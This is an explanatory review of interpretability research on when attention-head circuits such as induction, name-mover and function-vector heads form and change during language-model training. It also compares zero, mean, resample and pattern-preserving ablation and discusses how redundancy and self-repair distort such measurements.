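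They then gave each head in the circuit a score for induction, succession, name-moving and copy suppression. For each type, they added the scores of all heads in the circuit and normalised the sum across checkpoints. The resulting curves cover models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In most of these models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and performance on the greater-than task rose immediately afterward. Successor heads, which also contribute to that task, emerged around the same time. Name-movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on indirect object identification. Copy-suppression heads appeared on the same timescale, but how quickly they formed and how strong they became varied more between models. In Pythia, these heads help with indirect object identification because they mostly lower the logit of the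 wrong name. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name.

Pythia's checkpoints give only a rough measure of how close "just before" is. The range for name-movers contains only three of them, at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. If a head's curve rises one checkpoint before the task's curve, the real gap could be anything from a few steps to nearly 2,000.

Larger models didn't learn these tasks any sooner once they were past a certain size. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this may be because the heads form no faster in larger models. Among the Pythia models, those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. If the timing of name-mover heads determines how soon a model learns the task, those heads should appear late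 in the two largest models. Tigges and colleagues left those two out of the circuit search because of the compute required, so this prediction remains untested.

Gould and colleagues had already followed successor heads through training, in Pythia models and in a medium-sized GPT-2 from Stanford. At each checkpoint they recorded the highest successor score of any head in the model, and they observed no consistent phase change like the one for induction heads. This is compatible with the Pythia result above, since a head type can appear in the same broad window in several models without a sudden jump. The measurements also differ, because Tigges and colleagues used their own version of the successor score and combined it across the heads in a circuit.

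Gould and colleagues present the emergence of these heads as evidence that the heads help the model reach a low loss. This is weak evidence on its own, because a structure can appear during training as a by-product of something else that lowers the loss.

### Other architectures and random seeds

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained on other data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B with two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. It uses only about 1 billion of them for each token, because a token passes through 8 of the 64 small networks in each layer.

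Xu tested eight to ten checkpoints per model on 2,000 sequences, each containing a random pair "A B" and later a second A. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its typical attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is above 50. The milestone for previous-token heads in the table requires 30 heads with a selectivity of at least 30.

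| Training tokens (billions) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tested checkpoint with fewer than three induction heads | 1.1 | 10 | none available |
| First tested checkpoint with at least three | 6.3 | 23 | 20 |
| First tested checkpoint with at least 30 previous-token heads | 6.3 | 117 | 20 |
| Whole training run | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

Sparse early checkpoints may explain part of why induction heads appear to form three or four times later in OLMo and OLMoE than in Pythia. OLMoE's induction heads already existed at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they could have formed at any point before that. In OLMo, two of the three heads in the final circuit had passed the threshold by the checkpoint at 10 billion tokens, and the previous checkpoint is at 2 billion. Those two may well have formed within the range that Olsson and colleagues found,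 and only the third was clearly late.

That delay could come from the training text, the architecture or other settings, because the models differ in several ways. Batch size doesn't explain it, since Pythia and OLMo both process about 2.1 million tokens per step. The delay could also be due to chance, because Xu used models trained by others and had only one run of each.

In Pythia 1B, a separate check at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) found a head with an induction selectivity of 125. At least one induction head therefore existed by then, which fits the timing from the circuits. The head that was strongest at the end of training began to change even earlier. Between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, its participation ratio, Xu's measure of how varied a head's outputs are on the test sequences, rose about tenfold. Its induction selectivity was still below 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and was 172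 at the next checkpoint tested, at 6.3 billion. A high participation ratio isn't specific to induction heads, but this sequence shows that when a head "forms" depends on the score used.

Attention patterns form at different points in training. Many heads in trained models put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In OLMo, 7% of heads did this after 117 billion training tokens and 70% after 264 billion, long after the induction heads had formed.

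Measuring how much of the timing is due to chance requires several runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the data order. There is less evidence from such runs than from comparisons of model sizes. *PolyPythias* reports stability across ten seeds in downstream performance, internal representations and the overall dynamics of the weights. None of these measures identifies a particular head, so induction heads could still form at very different times in different runs. Xu cites six runs of a 51-million-parameter model in which different heads took on the same function, which suggests that training reproduces the type of head more reliably than its location.

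Even training with many seeds would not fully settle whether the heads cause the ability. If the ability appeared early whenever the heads did across twenty runs, that would rule out a coincidence in timing, but something else that varies from run to run could still cause both.

### Previous-token heads come before induction heads

In an induction circuit that works by K-composition, the induction head needs information from a previous-token head. The OLMo column in the table doesn't show which of the two forms first. It lists induction heads at 23 billion tokens and previous-token heads at 117 billion, but the second figure is the milestone for 30 previous-token heads, and one may be enough to supply an induction head.

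Small models are easier to track closely during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. Its previous-token heads formed first, and its induction heads formed in the next stage, as the token-loss difference rose.

They divided training into stages without looking at attention. Instead they used the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models whose parameters can change in some directions without changing the loss. The coefficient describes how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

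$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. Take a model with a single weight $w$. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the bound is $\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A low coefficient therefore means a flat valley with many nearly equivalent settings.

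Nobody can compute this volume directly for 3 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead sampled settings $w$ close to a checkpoint $w^*$, with a preference for low loss, and measured how much higher the loss was on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*) \right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

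The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ examples, the posterior concentrates on the kind of solution that has the lowest value of approximately

$$n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*) \log n$$

The first term rewards low loss and the second penalises a high coefficient. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, its lower loss gives it an advantage of 10, but its higher coefficient adds a penalty of 69, so the simple solution is preferred. Above roughly 9,100 examples, the complex one is preferred. As data accumulates, the preferred solution can therefore switch suddenly to one with lower loss and a higher coefficient.

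By analogy, Hoogland and colleagues placed a stage boundary wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off during training, which gave five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer phrases, and positional information became useful. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

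These boundaries come from the loss alone, so their agreement with the head scores is less circular than that of a window taken from the token-loss difference. The theory fits more loosely, because it describes Bayesian inference near a minimum and these checkpoints come from ordinary training that is still under way. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence for a fundamental link preliminary. The coefficient also shows only that the model's structure is changing, not what has formed, so the researchers needed attention scores to recognise the change as the formation of induction heads.

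Previous-token heads form before induction heads, as one would expect if induction heads depend on them to form, but the order has another possible explanation. Knowing the previous token helps predict common three-token phrases, so a previous-token head reduces the loss even in a model without induction heads. It could form first just because it is useful sooner.

A single head can also change during training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole meaningful units, such as a name that spans several tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest unit-copying heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The paper reasonably suggests that unit copying may develop out of token copying, but these scores don't show whether the earlier stage was necessary.

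### From timing to cause

Tigges and colleagues report that the heads appear at about the same time as the model learns the tasks, and conclude that the heads are probably responsible for the model's ability to do them.

The training data could instead explain why models of different sizes learn a skill at about the same time. Tigges and colleagues discuss the quantization model of neural scaling, according to which models learn skills in order of how often they are needed in the data. On that account, every Pythia model would reach a given skill at about the same point in training. Their results lend this some support. The pronoun and verb-agreement tasks rely mostly on MLPs and involve little attention-head activity, yet models of different sizes learned those tasks at similar times too. Consistent timing across sizes can therefore be explained without a particular type of head.

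Restricting the scores to heads in the circuit makes the evidence more than observational, because EAP-IG includes a head only if corrupting its connections should change the model's performance. It should leave out a head that forms at the right moment but contributes nothing to the task. The restricted scores therefore give approximate evidence that the model uses these heads at each checkpoint, which a plot of all heads' scores doesn't provide.

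But the same step makes it more likely that the heads and the ability will seem to emerge together. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits are generally not meaningful at early checkpoints, where the model still performs badly. A head might copy names perfectly at 1 billion tokens, in a model that first solves the task at 4 billion. There is no good reason for the search to include the head before the model can do the task, so its score might not enter the total until 4 billion. The curves would then show the head and the ability emerging together, although the head was already copying names 3 billion tokens earlier. Plotting the scores of all heads next to those of the heads in the circuit would reveal such cases.

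Normalising adds a smaller problem. If each curve is divided by its own maximum, a rise in the total from 0.01 to 0.1 looks the same as a rise from 0.1 to 1. It is also not entirely clear whether the curves show sums or single heads. The description of the method gives sums over all heads in the circuit, but a later passage says the same plot shows only the top head of each type. With sums, several weak heads can look like one strong head.

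The causal claim is better supported for some heads than for others. Name-movers write the answer directly to the output. In the Pythia models with a working circuit for indirect object identification, path patching attributed more than 70% of the heads' direct effect on the logit difference to name-movers and copy-suppression heads. The evidence is weaker for the greater-than task. Earlier studies found that MLPs contribute to it, but Tigges and colleagues tracked only attention heads, so a late-forming MLP could have determined when the models learned the task. Successor behaviour in the circuit also declines later in training while performance holds up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance simply depends on those heads.

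Even name-movers may not explain when the model learned the task, since they depend on S-inhibition heads to steer them towards "Mary". A circuit works only once all its essential parts have formed, so the name-movers could have formed first and had no visible effect on performance until the S-inhibition heads appeared. Tigges and colleagues plotted the emergence of four types of head, but S-inhibition heads were not among them.

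## How circuits change after they have formed

Once a Pythia model has learned a task such as indirect object identification, it rarely gets worse at that task, but the heads that perform it can change. Tigges and colleagues followed up to five heads of each type through the training of Pythia-160m. Head L4H6 began to behave like a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its successor behaviour near the end of training, just as L11H0 began to show more of it. Task performance stayed level throughout. Heads kept their roles in earlier studies, which trained models on at most 50 million tokens, so turnover may appear only in longer runs.

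The copy and successor scores don't depend on attention, so L4H6 and L5H9 must have changed what they write, not just where they attend, unless the early-layer representations of those tokens changed instead.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, may keep performance stable, but they didn't test this. Self-repair usually refers to a trained model with fixed weights, whereas L4H6 lost its role through changes in the weights. Self-repair could still be connected to that change. If a backup head fills in whenever L4H6 contributes less, the training loss hardly rises as L4H6 drifts, so training does little to restore its role.

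A head's effect depends on the checkpoint, and a head that used to help can become harmful. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three heads in the same layer on one task. L7H4 contributed early, L7H5 was prominent at step 3,000, and L7H2 still helped at the end of training. By step 32,000, removing L7H4 or L7H5 improved the result.

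### How much of a circuit survives

Researchers often compare circuits by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a circuit consists of heads a, b, c and d at one checkpoint and of a, b, e and f at a later one. Two of the six heads are in both circuits, so their similarity is 0.33, although half of the original circuit remains. A circuit that grows from two heads to six without losing any also scores 0.33, so the measure can't distinguish replacement from growth.

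Tigges and colleagues compared the circuit at each checkpoint, including MLPs as well as heads, with the circuits at all earlier checkpoints, giving recent ones the most weight. Circuits tended to be more stable in larger models and fluctuated more in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. The handovers in Pythia-160m therefore come from one of the less stable models. Stability also depended on the task, and the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed significantly even late in training.

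The difference between sizes may arise because more heads share each role in larger models. Losing one of ten heads that copy names changes the similarity less than losing one of two.

Some of the fluctuation probably comes from the circuit search rather than from changes in the model. A head that is only marginally needed to meet the 80% criterion can drop out of the circuit at one checkpoint and return at the next without changing its function. The number of components also varied considerably in some models, which lowers the similarity even when no head is replaced.

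In a model with 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads kept their copying behaviour throughout training, even when the researchers altered the training data to strengthen or weaken these heads. The paper describes its observations as preliminary, but suggests that circuits in small models are relatively rigid. This seems to contradict the finding that smaller Pythia models have less stable circuits. Both could be right, because a head can keep copying while a task's circuit includes it at one checkpoint and omits it at the next.

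### Induction heads that stop doing induction

Xu checked whether the heads in the induction circuit changed during training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, counting the heads above the selectivity threshold of 50 at each checkpoint as the circuit. The first and final circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, so about two thirds of the heads that were in either circuit were in only one of them. Other thresholds between 30 and 100 gave similarities from 0.2 to 0.5. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of four heads from Pythia 1B's 128 would have an average similarity below 0.02.

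Pythia and OLMo have the same similarity for different reasons. OLMo lost no heads, and its circuit grew from one head to three. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong heads dropped out of the circuit. The selectivity of the top two heads in OLMoE's first circuit fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Pythia's L5H7 started at 164, almost level with the leading head, and fell to around the threshold, while L7H0, which was absent from Pythia's first circuit, reached 113.

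By contrast, attention sinks, the heads that put most of their attention on the first token, all remained sinks once they had formed in Pythia and OLMoE. Their number rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

A head that loses the induction pattern might still contribute to induction. To check, Xu set the outputs of such heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token on random sequences. The table gives the change in accuracy at the end of training. The last column compares this change, in standard deviations, with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

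| Model | Heads removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Difference from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Three former induction heads, now attention sinks | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| OLMoE | L10H2, a former induction head, now an attention sink | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | L6H1, a former induction head, now a duplicate-token head | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE | L3H15, always a duplicate-token head | −3.2 | −5.6 |

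Removing Pythia's three induction heads when they first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. By the end of training, they had become attention sinks, and removing them made no difference. In OLMoE, L6H1 came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, and removing it still hurt performance. Whether a former induction head still matters seems to depend on what it does now. L3H15 never had the induction pattern but was just as important as L6H1, so a search for induction patterns in the final model would miss both heads.

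These results have several limits. The models got only about 4 to 5% of the predictions right at the end of training, and Xu estimated the effect of random removals from just four to eight draws. Induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE.

It is also unclear how duplicate-token heads help with induction. Xu describes finding the earlier occurrence of a token as a step in the induction mechanism. It is a step in the pointer-arithmetic version but not in the standard circuit, and pointer arithmetic needs position information in the residual stream, which OLMoE doesn't add. The ablations show that OLMoE relies on these heads for induction, but not which later components read their output.

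### Verb agreement moves to another head

After "The key to the cabinet", a model should prefer "is" to "are". It predicts the verb at the position of "cabinet", so it has to carry the information that "key" is singular to that position. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds do this.

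Their measure is the agreement gap $G$, the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. They tested each head in two ways. Replacing its output with an average over many sentences gives its necessity, the share of the gap that disappears. Replacing it with the head's output on the opposite sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", gives its sufficiency. This is how far the model's preference moves towards the one it has for the opposite sentence:

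$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{opp}}}$$

$G_{\text{avg}}$ and $G_{\text{swap}}$ are the gaps after the two replacements, and $G_{\text{opp}}$ is the gap on the opposite sentence, with the same verb in the numerator. In the final Pythia-1B, $G$ is 3.48 and $G_{\text{opp}}$ is −3.48. Averaging the output of head L13H7 reduces the gap to 1.15, which gives a necessity of 67%. Swapping it changes the gap to −1.25, which gives a sufficiency of 68%.

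The models learned agreement quickly. No model got even 2% of the sentence pairs right at step 512. Pythia-1B got 99% right at step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training. The heads behind this stable performance changed, as the lower of the two scores for each head shows:

| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 48% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
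| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

L15H7 was the most important head at step 2,000, but an analysis of the final model would give almost no sign that it had ever mattered.

The leading head also changed in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs between step 2,000 and the end of training. Two of those six had sudden spikes in the loss. The leading head changed in four of the eight runs without spikes. The set of the three most important heads changed in every run.

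This is compatible with the earlier finding that agreement in Pythia relies mostly on MLPs, since at least one head must still move information from the subject to the verb.

The MLP neurons that supply this information were more stable than the heads. In Pythia-1B, reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 neurons at the subject's position at step 2,000, but only 21 at step 18,000. All 21 had been among the 42 needed at step 8,000. The number later rose and ended at 31, but most of the same neurons remained.

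Yao and colleagues traced which head a neuron's signal passes through by changing the neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while holding fixed what one head read from the neuron's position. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the signals mostly went through L15H7, but by the end they mostly went through L13H7. Much of the model's representation of number therefore stayed in place while its route to the verb changed.

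Yao and colleagues don't explain the change. It may have happened because later layers can process the output of a head in layer 13, but not that of a head in layer 15, the model's last. The simplified circuit they built for the final model has 18 neurons, eight of them in layers 14 and 15. But the other runs don't fit this explanation well. Of the six changes in Pythia-410M, three were to an earlier layer, two to a later one and one to another head in the same layer.

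They do hypothesize that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for forming the sparser one, but they didn't test this. L13H7 might have formed just as early in a model without L15H7, because the neurons that supply the number signal could still have been there. It might even have formed earlier, because while L15H7 handles agreement, the model makes fewer of the errors that would otherwise train L13H7.

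### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt propose a similar scaffold for function-vector heads, which write a summary of the task shown in a prompt's examples. For the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", the summary would represent something like "give the opposite".

They identify these heads by their effect on the output. First they average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffle the answers in a prompt, for example to "hot: small, big: cold", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Finally, they insert the averaged output into the model's run on the shuffled prompt and measure how much the correct answer gains:

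$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. The final score is an average over many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of a model's heads as function-vector heads, and do the same for induction heads.

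In trained models, induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. The two groups share no heads in seven of the 12 models studied and 5 to 15% in the others. Their scores are still related, since a typical function-vector head in most models has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Many function-vector heads at first had induction scores comparable to those of specialised induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

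Yin and Steinhardt conjecture from this that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, induction gives the model a simple way to use examples, which helps it learn the more effective mechanism that later replaces induction.

But the trajectories can't show that induction helped function-vector heads form, because all seven models developed induction heads and there is no model without them for comparison. Without induction, function-vector heads might have formed later or at the same time. They might even have formed earlier, if acting as induction heads had delayed their specialisation.

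No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head, but this is only weak evidence that one mechanism needs the other. Induction heads appear about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads, so a head that does both jobs at different times will usually do induction first, whether or not that helps it do the other job later. The opposite order would require a function-vector head to start doing induction late in training. Xu's results for Pythia 1B show that induction heads can form late, so the absence of such a change is still some evidence.

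A shared requirement could also produce the same trajectories. In the prompt above, the answers follow the colons. A head that attends from the last colon to the tokens after the earlier ones is doing induction, but the same attention pattern would also suit a head that gathers information about the task from the answers. Both uses could rely on previous-token heads to mark which tokens came after a colon. Function-vector heads might then need the previous-token signal in order to form, but not induction heads. Copying might just be the first use of that signal to develop during training.

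A head's function-vector score is also an uncertain guide to when the head itself changed, because the score depends on whether later layers can use the head's output. A head might encode the task by step 5,000 but score near zero until later layers learn to use that encoding at step 16,000. Its score would then rise because of a change elsewhere in the model.

Yin and Steinhardt consider a different explanation, that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention becomes more varied, even if it still performs induction in some contexts. They object that their ablations indicate that function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter for few-shot accuracy. This is a good argument against all function-vector heads being mixtures, but the heads that seem to switch could still be mixed.

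Some of the same heads had low induction scores throughout training, which is also a problem for the precursor conjecture. It shows that an individual head doesn't have to pass through an induction stage. Heads of this type may still form only in models where *other* heads do induction.

Some of the heads that Xu found had stopped doing induction might be function-vector heads. Xu tested them on random tokens, which contain no task to summarise, so a function-vector head might well attend to the first token there and look like an attention sink. This would be easy to check by scoring Xu's former induction heads on few-shot prompts, since Xu's study and Yin and Steinhardt's both used one-billion-parameter Pythia models.

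## Removing heads from a trained model

Xu set the outputs of former induction heads to zero to test whether the models still used them. Yao and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over many sentences. These two forms of ablation can give different results for the same head, so an ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the head's output.

### Four ways to remove a head

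To ablate a head, researchers run the model on a text, replace the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, let the later layers run on the changed stream, and compare the output with the original.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What is left of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing |
| Mean | The head's average output over many texts | Whatever it writes regardless of the text |
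| Resample | The head's output on another, usually unrelated text | A realistic output with the wrong content |
| Pattern-preserving | Zeros, while all heads keep their attention weights from the normal run | Its influence on where later heads attend |

Suppose a head writes 12 along one direction of the residual stream on the current text, 10 on average and 7 on some other text. Zero ablation lowers the value along that direction by 12, mean ablation by 2 and resample ablation by 5. If a neuron in a later MLP fires only when this value is above 5, it still fires after mean or resample ablation but not after zero ablation. A researcher who tried only zero ablation might conclude that the neuron depends on information from this head, although it only depends on a constant unrelated to the text.

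Yin and Steinhardt chose mean ablation because zero ablation can put a model into a state unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation can do this too. If a head outputs either 12 or −12 depending on the text, its average is 0, which it never outputs. The choice of texts also matters, because a function-vector head's average over many prompts for one task still contains its summary of that task. Replacing the head's output with this average would leave its main contribution in place. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their whole set of tasks, which should remove most of what is specific to any one of them.

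Resample ablation replaces a head's output on one text with its output on a second text, which keeps the replacement within the head's normal range. Rushing and Nanda (2024) used it for most of their experiments in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. However, the replacement can add misleading information. A name-mover's output from another sentence promotes another name, so the measured damage can include the effect of the wrong name as well as the loss of the right one.

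Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs. In the first, they ran the model normally, saved every head's attention weights and discarded the output. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and forced all heads to use the saved weights. Removing the head could then affect later heads only through their values, that is, through what they copy.

Pattern-preserving ablation can make a previous-token head look nearly useless even if induction is impossible without it. In the standard induction circuit, a previous-token head supplies the keys of an induction head, and keys affect only the attention weights. Since the method freezes those weights, the induction head should keep attending to the right token after the previous-token head is removed, whereas an ordinary zero ablation would disrupt its attention.

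### Why Olsson and colleagues trusted their results only for attention-only models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models. They removed one head at a time, at checkpoints throughout training, and measured the loss on 10,000 texts. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the small attention-only models.

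Removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger, as if the damage had improved the model's use of context. Olsson and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Removing a head that stores common phrases might raise the loss to 3.3 at the 50th token but only to 2.8 at the 500th, because by then the model can copy some of those phrases from earlier in the text. The difference grows to 0.5, even though the model now predicts both tokens less well.

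Confidence in the attention-only results comes from the mathematics of those models. Once the attention weights are frozen, every head is a linear function of its input. Apart from a rescaling at the end, the logits are then a sum of terms, one for each path through the model. The path that goes straight from the current token to the output contains no information about earlier tokens, so everything the model gains from context must pass through at least one head. Removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that pass through it, so the size of the effect measures the head's contribution.

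In a model with MLPs, this no longer works. Removing a head can push neurons past a threshold, as in the example above, and damage the model even if the head had no meaningful role. An MLP might also use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one head at a time would make both look unimportant. This is why Olsson and colleagues were less sure, for small models with MLPs, that induction heads produce *most* of the token-loss difference.

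No ablations were run on the large models. The computation needed to test every head grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, because larger models have more heads and each test takes more computation. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 21 times as much computation.

They also acknowledge that removing one head from an attention-only model measures only what the model loses while all the other heads are still there. If two heads do similar work, each may look less important than it is.

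### How redundancy hides a head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in the second layer. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to give that character's label. The labels are drawn at random for every input, so the model cannot memorise them and has to find the matching character in the context.

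The trained model is right 99.99% of the time. To confirm that this accuracy comes from the second layer, Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. They then measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads behaved to some extent like induction heads, and Head 3 was the strongest.

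Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other head had almost no visible effect, so no head seems to matter much when only one is removed. Singh and colleagues then switched off all the second-layer heads except one. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, about the same as the other seven heads together. Several of the weaker heads also did well alone, and a head's accuracy on its own closely tracked its induction strength.

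Suppose, for example, that a model chooses between two labels, and that three heads raise the logit of the correct label, relative to the wrong one, by 6, 3 and 3. These contributions add up, and a total of $x$ gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| Heads left in the model | Total logit difference | Probability of the correct label | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | 99.999% | 0.00001 |
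| A and C (B removed) | 9 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
| B and C (A removed) | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |
| Only A | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 |
| Only B | 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |

Head A supplies half of the total logit difference, but removing it lowers the probability by only a quarter of a percentage point. Adding it to a model with no other heads raises the probability by almost 50 points. The head contributes 6 logits in both cases, but the effects differ because the probability is already close to its maximum when heads B and C are present.

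Accuracy shows even less of a head's effect than probability does. An answer counts as right whenever the correct label has the highest logit, so in this example accuracy would stay at 100% after removing any single head. Measuring the logit difference directly would show each head's contribution, as long as the contributions are additive.

Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who rely only on removing heads may wrongly dismiss parts of a network as irrelevant. Keeping a single head can instead overstate its importance, because a head that can do a task when the others are removed may add very little in the full model. The two tests are more informative together, and in this case they show that the model normally uses several induction heads but could do the task with fewer.

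### Self-repair

In the example above, removing A doesn't change what B and C do. Self-repair is harder to correct for than this kind of redundancy, because later components change their output when a head is missing, and measuring logits instead of accuracy doesn't correct for that change.

The best-known heads that compensate for the removal of others are the backup name-movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Because of these backups, removing only the regular name-movers understates how important the regular ones are to the intact model.

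In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found similar compensation in factual recall. When they removed a whole attention layer, another attention layer made up for part of the loss. They were surprised to find this in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which trains the model to work with parts missing and would be an obvious explanation for backups. Singh and colleagues didn't use dropout either, and their model still developed redundant heads.

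#### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a head's effect other components restore. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing else in the model responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. They define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

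$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, resample ablation usually brings that effect close to zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, and the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the lost direct effect.

Self-repair can also be negative. If removing the same head lowers the logit by 0.9, self-repair is −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head. The measure combines repair and breakage, so a value near zero could mean that no other component reacted or that the two cancelled out. For a previous-token head, most of the measurable effect may be breakage, since such a head works mainly by supplying information to later heads.

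Rushing and Nanda tested each head of Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of the Pile, and also tested other models. The models partly repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers. The repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by assuming that the model repairs a fixed share of every loss, such as 70%.

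#### Repair without a backup

Some of the repair doesn't involve another head or neuron at all. Before the final residual stream becomes logits, LayerNorm divides it by a scaling factor proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and nothing else changes, the correct token's logit changes by

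$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit was 10 and the head's direct effect on it was 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in the scaling factor offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. If the ratio is 1.06, the change is $0.6 - 0.53 = +0.07$, so the logit rises even though the head was helpful.

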